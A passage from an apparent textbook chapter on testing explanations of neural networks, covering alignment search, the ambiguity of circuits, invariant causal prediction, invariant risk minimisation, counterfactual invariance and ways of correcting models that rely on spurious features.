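The search is hard because a network may spread one variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs.

Suppose we guess that h₁ stands for p, and we swap h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The algorithm predicts "true", because p and q are now both 1. But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the sum is 1.54 and the network answers "false". The guess is wrong because the two activations are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives two coordinates that equal p and q, and swapping those always gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

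*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation automatically. The experimenter chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, then repeats these steps for many pairs of inputs:

1. Rotate the activations from the base and the source.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish its computation.
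4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error.

The search changes only the rotation, not the network's weights. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns how many coordinates to assign to each variable.

The rotation is the alignment map. On the hierarchical equality task, Geiger and colleagues found a map with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They also found that the activations for "the left pair matches" could not be split into separate representations of the two items, so the network had computed the relation itself.

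A second task also produced a score of 100%, but the score was misleading. A language model had to determine whether one sentence implied another when the two differed in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The activations that seemed to represent "the first word implies the second" turned out to contain the identities of both words. Replacing both identities also replaces the relation between the words, so the activations passed the test before the network had computed that relation. A perfect score shows that the activations contain enough information to determine the variable and that later layers respond as the algorithm predicts, but the network may not have computed the variable at that point.

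### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) how many explanations pass tests of this kind. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, so it was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

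When run alone, 85 of the circuits computed XOR perfectly. Reading each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate gave an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. One neuron can have several readings because the reading depends on which activations we choose to count as logical 1. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if only an activation of 0 counts as logical 0, and AND if an activation of 1 does too.

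Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. These mappings are stronger evidence of ambiguity than the 45,543 readings, because a reading only had to be consistent from one layer to the next, whereas a mapping also had to predict the results of interventions.

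When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of all the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The counts of circuit readings are too low because the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

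When networks of a fixed size learned more logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates, with no clear change after that. Training on more tasks leaves a network less spare capacity, so large models trained on many tasks may be less ambiguous than their size suggests. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones was still ambiguous. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' computation.

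### A theorem about unrestricted maps

A rotation is a simple alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, the test excludes no algorithm that solves the task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of all finite texts.
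2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly on every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network. The alignment map can be any one-to-one function, and the interventions use only values the network produces on real inputs, with or without earlier swaps.

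The proof uses the fact that the real numbers are uncountable. A countable set of inputs produces a countable set of activations, so a map can give each activation its own number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, along with any earlier swaps, and therefore determines every variable that the algorithm could compute. A swap combines coordinates from different runs, usually in a combination that no ordinary run produces. The map can send this combination to unused activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts, so it is in effect a lookup table of the correct output for every swap.

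M3 shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a tester uses only the two inputs in the toy data and wants to show that M3 computes "X or Z", as M4 does. The tester needs two coordinates, u₁ for X and u₂ for Z, and can choose this map:

| Coordinates (u₁, u₂) | Activations (h₁, h₂) | M3's output, h₁ | Prediction, "u₁ or u₂" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), from the input (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), from the input (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
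| (0, 1), only after a swap | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), only after a swap | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

M3 now matches "X or Z" on every swap, even though it does not use the side cue. The match comes from the map, which turns a swap of the side cue into a change in h₁.

No map could do this if the tester also ran M3 on X = 0, Z = 1, because the two algorithms disagree there even without a swap: M3 outputs 0 and "X or Z" gives 1. The theorem concerns algorithms that have the same outputs as the network on the inputs considered. It undermines claims about how a network gets its answers, but not the evidence from the answers themselves.

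### Perfect scores on random networks

Sutter and colleagues also trained such flexible maps in practice, using reversible neural networks on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was name completion, as in the earlier sentences about Mary and John. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order both times.

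Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models whose weights were still random. These models can't do the task, so they violate the fifth assumption and the theorem doesn't cover them. The result shows that the map had learned the task and the random network only produced the answers. On the hierarchical equality task, flexible maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on a random network.

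The theorem covers every algorithm, but Sutter and colleagues could not fit every algorithm in practice. When they tried to match a network trained on the hierarchical equality task to the rival algorithm that stores only the first item, even their flexible maps stayed at around 50%. They attribute this to the maps' limited capacity, since the first item did seem to be recoverable from the activations. A perfect map may therefore exist even if nobody can find it, so failing to find one is weak evidence against the algorithm.

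A randomly initialized network is a good control here, as it was for sparse autoencoders. If a method finds the algorithm equally well in an untrained network, its score is not evidence that the trained network learned the algorithm.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which would have prevented the error in the M3 example. A linear map preserves sums, so the activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0) would add up to those for (1, 1). The first activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0) would then add up to 1, but M3 can imitate "X or Z" only if both are 1.

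Linear maps also did better on the random networks. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a flexible map with eight layers was almost perfect throughout training. A linear map roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that linear maps can learn part of the task too.

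The restriction assumes that networks represent variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues think there is growing evidence of nonlinear representations in language models. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Both papers cite the same research on features that need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Sutter and colleagues call these features nonlinear, while the other paper calls them linear features with several dimensions.

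A linear map can still be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. A map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined coordinate between "man" and "woman" then changes "is" to "are", as if the model chose the verb by gender. The model uses the direction that controls the verb all the time, unlike the idle pathway in Makelov and colleagues' copying network.

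M3 has the same weakness, because nothing reads h₂. Let the new coordinates be

u₁ = h₂ and u₂ = h₁ − h₂,

so that M3's output is u₁ + u₂. The input X = 0, Z = 0 gives the coordinates (0, 0), and X = 0, Z = 1 gives (1, −1). Swapping u₁ from the second input into the first gives (1, 0), and the output changes from 0 to 1. In fact, M3 perfectly matches the algorithm "compute Z, compute X − Z, and add them" on every input and every swap. The side cue is a variable in that algorithm, yet M3 doesn't rely on it. Changing Z alone raises u₁ and lowers u₂ by the same amount, so the output stays the same.

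Requiring the map to be a rotation would exclude this one, because a rotation keeps the coordinates at right angles. It wouldn't exclude every misleading map, since a direction halfway between two others can be part of a rotation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found parasite features in real models on subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. As with the idle pathway, a tester can catch the error in M3 by also editing the input.

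### Testing the map on new data

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, or that a map learned from some inputs would work on others. A lookup table contains nothing about inputs left out when it was built. This suggests a second reply, which is to trust a map only if it works on data unlike the data used to find it.

Sutter and colleagues tried this on the task with the two names. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data. The perfect scores on random networks came from new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test was too easy. The tester has to change something irrelevant to the algorithm, such as which names occur.

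This reply works well against maps that memorise, but less well against parasite features. The linear map that makes M3 seem to add Z and X − Z works on every possible input, so testing it on new data would never reveal the problem.

### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. If two explanations both predict what a network will do and show how to change it, a practical user may not need to choose between them. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe a system differently but make the same predictions. In the XOR networks, preferring the simplest explanation would not have singled one out.

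In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then compare how similar the activations are within each family of variants and between the two families. If the models share an algorithm, a variant of one should be about as similar to the other model as to its own original. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that similarity can't distinguish the families.

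The test used six hand-built algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list, and two count. With 100 variants of each algorithm, the method distinguished all six. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting ones. All 600 models were right more than 96% of the time, so this is good evidence that activations contain information about the algorithm that accuracy doesn't.

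To test whether a new model relies on a spurious feature, one could compare it with a model known to follow a shortcut. But the comparison would need inputs that separate the cues. On the toy data, M1 and M2 have identical activations, so someone using this method would conclude that they share an algorithm.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether multiple circuits matter in language models. The researchers studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a prompt such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should output "D". They varied only how common the words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each model, they extracted three circuits per band and three for the control, 75 in total, with an algorithm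 that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

On average, two circuits from the same model shared about 37% to 79% of their combined connections, depending on the model. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and in the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were bigger. Someone comparing the circuits might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

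Further tests pointed the other way:

- Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found in only one band and added them to the core that all the bands shared. These connections improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- In the four larger models, the connections that at least three of the five conditions shared were enough to recover almost all of the circuits' accuracy.
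- When the researchers swapped activations between prompts from different bands, the four larger models output the source's word at least 94% of the time. This was almost exactly the rate for swaps within a band.

Repeated extractions from the same band also differed, although their circuits were equally accurate on each other's test data. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three extractions. Much of the difference between circuits therefore comes from the extraction. When several connections can serve the same function, tiny differences in the data determine which ones the algorithm keeps.

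The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's data, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the negative result on word frequency much more convincing, although the tests could still have missed differences inside a component or between positions in the text.

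One result is harder to reconcile with the title's "one mechanism". In the largest model, circuits extracted from rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, but circuits extracted from common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer ones. The full model was right at least 92.9% of the time in every word-frequency band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger, and it mostly reversed on a second task, subject–verb agreement. Even if the mechanism is the same, a circuit that works well on common inputs can leave out connections that matter on rarer ones, and someone who treats the circuit as a complete account of the model would miss them.

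Faithfulness scores can hide such omissions. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, even those the extraction removed. For the core that all the bands shared, keeping them raised the apparent accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### When several explanations are harmless

Having several explanations is harmless if they all give the same answer to the user's question. All the explanations of the XOR network agree on the output for each of the four inputs, so a user who only wants to know whether the network computes XOR can ignore their differences.

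The ambiguity matters when the explanations predict different outputs on untested inputs, as "output X" and "output Z" do when the cues conflict. A tester who has several explanations can compare their predictions to find an input where they differ, then run the model on it. This often takes less work than deciding which explanation is true.

It also matters when someone wants to change the model. An engineer who extracts a circuit from M4 using the toy data may find only the path through h₁ or only the path through h₂, because either path reproduces M4's outputs on that data. If the engineer finds only the path through h₁, the circuit looks like M1 and nothing seems to need repair.

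### What a unique answer requires

*Causal representation learning* studies when data determine the hidden variables that produced them. Researchers assume that an unknown function maps these variables to the observations, and they try to recover the variables by inverting that function. They count the solution as unique if it leaves only harmless details undetermined, such as the variables' order or units.

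No amount of unlabelled data can provide such an answer without further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues explain that a guarantee typically requires observations made under several different interventions on the hidden variables. One method they describe, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of examples that differ in a few unknown concepts. It provably recovers the concepts that vary across the pairs, up to order and scale, unless they always change together.

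The two cues always change together in the toy data, so no structural test on those inputs can rule out M2, just as patching couldn't distinguish it from M1.

Swapping h₂ distinguishes M4 from M3, as patching did, under the simple alignment in which h₁ and h₂ are separate variables. The tester learns that M4 combines two activations with an "or" and that M3 uses only one, but not which activation represents which cue. M3 would look the same if its output came from the side cue and the unused activation stored the core cue.

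A single new input with X = 0 and Z = 1 would rule out both M2 and M4 without looking inside the model. Structural evidence becomes useful when the tester can't get this input and can only remove the side cue from a positive example. Removing the cue gives (1, 0, 0), which rules out M2 but not M4.

X is 1 in both (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so comparing their activations now shows that h₂ follows the side cue. The tester can then swap h₂ from (1, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 0), which creates the state that X = 0, Z = 1 would have produced. After the swap, M4 outputs 1 and M3 outputs 0, which reveals M4's error on an input that the tester never had.

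This inference assumes that h₁ and h₂ would represent the same cues on the missing input as on the others. It also covers only values that some tested input produces. None of these inputs has the marker, so M5 still passes as a model that outputs X.

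## Invariance tests across changed conditions

The tests so far have required someone to separate the side cue from the core cue, by editing an input or by finding one on which the cues disagree. Sometimes the cues separate because conditions differ, as when two hospitals treat the same disease but use different scanners and see different patients. A relation that rests on causes should hold across such a change, while a spurious one may shift. An *environment* is one set of conditions under which people gather data, such as one hospital or one year.

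*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that must tell cows from camels. Most pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, so the network can classify the landscape instead, and it then fails on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand on grass, and 90% in pictures from another, the link between cows and grass varies in strength, but pooling the pictures hides that variation. Researchers usually shuffle their data before training, and Arjovsky and colleagues object that this destroys the information about which correlations are stable.

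### Two sites and five models

Suppose the side cue Z matches the core cue X in 90% of cases at site A and in 80% at site B. At both sites, X is 1 in half the cases, the mismatches are split evenly between (X = 1, Z = 0) and (X = 0, Z = 1), and the marker R is always 0. The correct label is X.

| Model | Error at site A (90% match) | Error at site B (80% match) | Error at each site if both have a 90% match |
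|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| M2 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| M3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| M4 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| M5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

M2's error doubles between the sites, while M1's stays at zero. If both sites have a 90% match, no model's error changes, so comparing the sites does not distinguish M1 from M2.

M2 still makes errors in that case, but a tester can attribute them to a wrong rule only because the labels are perfect. If clerks mislabel 10% of cases at random, M1's measured error is 10% at both sites, and M2's is 18% at site A and 26% at site B. A tester who had only M2 and site A couldn't tell whether the 18% came from a wrong rule or from bad labels.

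The test can detect M4 only if some of the mismatches have X = 0 and Z = 1. M5 passes regardless of the match rates, as long as R stays 0.

A change in error doesn't prove that a model relies on a spurious feature, either, because M1's error would also rise if Site B had blurrier images or more careless clerks. The formal methods therefore compare more than error rates.

### Invariant causal prediction

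Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure with a guarantee. They start from a target Y and a list of measured predictors x₁, …, xₚ, and assume that in every environment

Y = μ + γ₁x₁ + … + γₚxₚ + ε.

The coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment. The noise must be independent of the predictors in S*, the set of predictors with nonzero coefficients. The predictors themselves can change in any way from one environment to the next, and nobody has to know what changed. The direct causes of Y meet these conditions if the relations are linear, nothing intervenes on Y itself, and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes.

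The procedure, called *invariant causal prediction*, has three steps:

1. For every subset S of the predictors, including the empty set, test whether a single regression of Y on S fits all environments, with the same coefficients and the same spread of errors.
2. Reject S if the test fails at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Report only the predictors that belong to every accepted set.

Call the reported set Ŝ. The guarantee is

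P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The true set S* passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, it is one of the accepted sets, so the intersection of the accepted sets contains nothing outside S*.

With α at 5%, the procedure therefore selects a wrong predictor at most 5% of the time, though it may miss some of the right ones. With a single environment, the empty set fits, so the intersection is empty and the procedure selects nothing. A tester with only one dataset can split it into environments, for example by an earlier event, as long as the target did not affect the variable used for the split.

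Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the knockout experiments than in ordinary conditions, so they rejected the empty set of predictors. For a given activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference in YMR321C's activity between the two conditions, so the set containing only YPL273W passed.

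The same reasoning applies to the toy data. Suppose 50% of cases are positive at site A and 30% at site B, with match rates of 90% and 80% as before. The table uses a simplified test, which checks only whether the chance of a positive label, given the features in S, is the same at both sites.

| Set S | Chance of a positive label at A | Chance of a positive label at B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
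| Empty | 50% | 30% | rejected |
| Z | 90% when Z = 1 | 63% when Z = 1 | rejected |
| X | 100% when X = 1 | 100% when X = 1 | accepted |
| X and Z | 100% when both are 1 | 100% when both are 1 | accepted |

Only X belongs to both accepted sets. If half the cases were positive at both sites, the empty set would also be accepted and the procedure would identify no variables, although it would still reject Z alone.

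This procedure finds the features that stably predict the *label*. To find out what a finished model relies on, a tester can replace the label with the model's output. For M2, the set {Z} then passes and {X} fails, so the procedure identifies the side cue. Editing Z in an input shows the same thing faster, so comparing sites is more useful when a convincing edit is hard to make, as with the overall look of one hospital's X-rays.

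### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful predictors, and it has to test 2ᵖ subsets of them. An X-ray supplies only pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues let training search for the stable features instead. They divide a network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is best everywhere:

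minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), such that w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in each environment e separately,

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. If Φ passes on only the side cue, the best classifier at site A trusts it at 90% and the best one at site B trusts it at 80%, so no single classifier is best at both. If Φ passes on the core cue, one classifier is.

This problem is too hard to solve directly, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

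minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ is the whole model and w is a number that multiplies its output. If making the model slightly more or less confident would lower its loss at some site, the gradient there isn't zero, which adds a penalty to the training objective. λ sets the penalty's weight.

An example with a cause U and an effect V of the target Y shows why ordinary training doesn't find the stable rule by itself:

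U := noise with variance σ², Y := U + noise with variance σ², V := Y + noise with variance 1.

In one training environment σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. In the first, forecasting from U alone leaves an error variance of 10, while the best forecast from U and V leaves only about 0.9, so ordinary training puts most of its weight on V. The best weights on U and V are 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. Only the less accurate rule "forecast U" is the same in both, and its error doesn't grow if something sets V to a million. Minimising the error in the worst environment doesn't help. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the errors.

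"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method, IRM, on coloured handwritten digits. The label recorded whether the digit was 5 or higher, but it was deliberately wrong in a quarter of cases. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

| Training method | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
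|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

Although the IRM model's training did not specify that colour should be ignored, its accuracy came within about six points of that of a model trained without colour. However, the conditions were favourable because there was only one spurious feature, and its strength differed clearly between the two training environments.

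### How many environments the method needs

Real images contain many spurious features. For instance, many separate regions of a chest X-ray can reveal which hospital it came from. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments E are needed for a given number of spurious features d in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, the core features have the same relation to the label everywhere, the spurious features have a different average in each environment, and the input is a mixture of both. They assume unlimited data from each environment.

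If the mixture is linear, the IRM objective selects the best rule based on core features alone if and only if

E > d.

With fewer environments, a rule that also uses spurious features satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower training loss than the correct rule. If the spurious correlations are strong enough, even a rule that uses no core features can have a lower training loss than the correct one.

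An example with two spurious features and two sites shows why. Suppose that among positive cases, image brightness averages 2 at the first site and 1 at the second, while contrast averages 1 and 2. Negative cases have the same averages with the sign reversed, and the random variation is the same everywhere. Each feature's link to the label changes between sites, but their sum averages 3 among positive cases at both, so IRM can't distinguish the sum from a core feature. Adding a third site where both features average 2 among positive cases would rule out the sum, which averages 4 there, and no other combination of the two features is stable across all three sites.

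The coloured digits had two environments and one spurious feature, so IRM's success there fits the rule, although images are not linear mixtures. In hospital data, nobody knows the number of spurious features, but it probably exceeds the number of hospitals.

The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only core features on inputs close to those of the training environments, and all features elsewhere. Its answers differ from those of the best invariant rule on at most a fraction

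p = exp(−d · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

of the training data, where ε > 1 sets how wide a region counts as close. For d = 100 and ε = 2, this is about one input in 270,000. The IRM penalty is correspondingly tiny. In an environment far enough from the training ones, however, the model behaves like an ordinarily trained one on almost every input. If the spurious correlations are reversed there and strong enough, it is wrong on about 97.5% of inputs or more.

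This model is similar to M5, with "unlike the training environments" as its marker. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ordinary training in the nonlinear case. They prove that such a model exists and scores well, but not that training would find it, so their conclusion is too strong as a claim about training. The construction does show that a low penalty is poor evidence about how a model will behave in a very different environment.

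### Counterfactual invariance

Environments reveal a spurious feature through differences between groups of inputs. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property that testers want for individual inputs. Let W(z) be the input as it would have been had Z been z. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(W(z)) = f(W(z′)) for all values z and z′,

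on all inputs except a set with probability zero. This is what an edited-input test checks for one input at a time.

Under this definition, a model must do slightly more than avoid relying on Z, because changing Z can change other parts of the input. Suppose a model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, and Z is the reviewer's sentiment. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful. A counterfactually invariant model has to ignore the detail that comes from enthusiasm, even if this makes its predictions less accurate.

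Nobody observes the same reviewer in two moods. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that any counterfactually invariant model must meet on ordinary data in which somebody has recorded Z. The right condition depends on the causal structure:

- If the label causes the features, as a disease causes its signs on an X-ray, the output must be independent of Z *among cases with the same label*.
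- If the features cause the label and a common cause links the label to Z, the output must be independent of Z *overall*. For example, the type of product might affect both the sentiment of reviews and the number of helpful votes.
- If the features cause the label and the link to Z comes only from how people selected the data, the first condition applies again, provided that the parts of the input unaffected by Z contain everything else needed to predict the label.

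An invariance test can fail a good model if it requires the wrong kind of invariance. A perfect pneumonia detector would report the disease in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH, so its output would depend on the hospital across all patients, but not among patients with the same diagnosis.

The same difference in rates can mislead a tester who uses the IRM criterion. Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others at both hospitals. A patient with a shadow then has an 81% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 9% chance at the NIH. The shadow is a core feature, but the chance of pneumonia given a shadow still differs between the hospitals because the stable relation runs from the disease to the shadow. Rosenfeld and colleagues' model avoids this problem by keeping the label rates equal across environments. So does a theorem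 by Veitch and colleagues, which states conditions under which the most accurate counterfactually invariant model in one environment is also the most accurate such model in another, when only the spurious link differs.

On the toy data, the condition within each label works better than a comparison between sites. Among cases with the same label, M2's output varies with Z, and so does M4's when the label is 0. Site A's data alone show this, so the test still works when both sites have a 90% match. But someone must have recorded Z, which usually requires already suspecting that it matters, and the cues must sometimes disagree. In the original data, Z never varies among cases with the same label, so all five models pass.

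Meeting the condition doesn't prove counterfactual invariance, because opposite effects on different inputs can cancel, and Z may have values that never occur in the data. Veitch and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of observational data.

### Choosing a model and auditing one

Invariance can guide training, as in IRM, or serve as a check on a finished model. Good results from training are weak evidence in an audit, because a penalty for differences between environments reduces those differences only in the environments used for training. Rosenfeld and colleagues' constructed model shows that they can be small there without staying small elsewhere. An auditor should therefore hold back at least one environment that played no part in training or in the choice of settings. The auditor doesn't need to know what training method was used, and can reject a model even if it came from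 the best method available.

Invariance tests also apply to explanations of a model's internals, which Lee and colleagues argue should hold on out-of-distribution inputs as well as familiar ones. In their hypothetical example, a neuron in a translation model detects either doctors or men, and new data in which some men are not doctors would show which.

### Corrections when counter-examples are rare

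Researchers often divide a dataset into groups by label and spurious feature instead of by site. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a model that relies on a spurious feature when few examples contradict the spurious correlation. They did not test IRM or invariant causal prediction. They note that ordinary training has sometimes matched the leading correction methods in independent benchmarks.

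They used five image datasets:

- **Squares:** the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the spurious feature.
- **CelebA Smiling:** whether a celebrity is smiling, with the opacity of an added watermark.
- **CelebA Blond:** whether a celebrity is blond, with gender.
- **Camelyon17:** whether tissue contains breast cancer, with a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
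- **Follicles:** the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size.

Follicles kept its natural correlation. Each of the others was made into a symmetric version, in which the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of images, and an asymmetric version, in which only one of the four groups was rare. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so a rare group had 8 images for training and 2 for validation.

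Ordinary accuracy gave almost no sign of the problem. On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, the uncorrected network classified 99% of the validation images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 55.3% on test images with equal numbers from each group, and to 9.2% on the group where it did worst.

Among the correction methods, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. *Group DRO* retrains the whole network with more weight on the groups that have the highest loss. *P-ClArC* finds a direction in the activations that represents the spurious feature and removes it, and *RR-ClArC* penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) generates edited images that change the network's answer. A teacher then labels these images, and the method adds those whose correct label did not change to the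 training data.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups when the methods that need group labels received the true ones.

| Method | Squares, symmetric | Smiling, symmetric | Blond, symmetric | Camelyon17, symmetric | Camelyon17, asymmetric | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| DFR | 52.1% | 57.5% | 73.1% | 63.2% | **81.8%** | 82.7% |
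| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% | 65.9% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | **81.3%** | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | **94.5%** | **79.6%** | **79.1%** | 78.7% | 75.4% | **83.9%** |

CFKD performed best on six of the nine dataset versions, but its teacher was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data to stand in for a human expert. This gave CFKD information about the intended rule that the other methods lacked. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that the network had already memorised. The ranking is specific to this setting, but the improvements over the uncorrected networks show that correction is possible with very few counter-examples.

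Choosing the best version of each method was harder. With two validation images in a rare group, one of them can change the average over the four groups by 12.5 percentage points. On the asymmetric version of CelebA Blond, P-ClArC did best at the first layer on the validation images but at the sixth on the test images. An auditor with so few counter-examples would have the same difficulty telling a corrected model from an uncorrected one.

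The groups may also be unknown. Delzer and Bender tried to recover them by clustering attribution maps, but got usable labels for only five of the nine versions, mostly after sorting the clusters by hand. In one group of 30 images that the clustering picked out in CelebA Smiling, only 20% had the right label for the watermark. On Camelyon17, the clustering sometimes picked out images with a black bar across them instead of those with the colour cast. The bar occurred in only one class, so it was a second, unplanned spurious feature.

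### Changing the task instead of the data

A tester can also change the model's task. If a model has learned the law behind its data, it should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on the same law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a test they call an *inductive bias probe*. It measures how the model itself generalises after further training, which an ordinary probe does not.

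The tester first specifies the *state* that should matter, such as the position of the pieces on a game board. They then generate many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state, adapt the model to each one, and examine its answers on new inputs. In the simplest version, with answers of 0 or 1, they compute two scores:

- *Respecting state:* how often two inputs with the same state get the same answer.
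- *Distinguishing state:* how often two inputs with different states get different answers.

We need to test both whether a model treats inputs with the same state alike and whether it distinguishes inputs with different states, because a model that always gives the same answer would pass the first test perfectly. In the toy example, the state is X. A model that had learned to represent only Z would give different answers for (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) on many new tasks, even though they have the same state.

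In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even for solar systems outside its training data. They then compared its behaviour on new tasks with that of an ideal learner given the true state (relative positions, relative velocities and masses). The transformer's answers showed little bias towards that state.

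They also fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they found a nonsensical law of gravity, and different samples of the data gave different laws. In the board game Othello, models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the state of the board.

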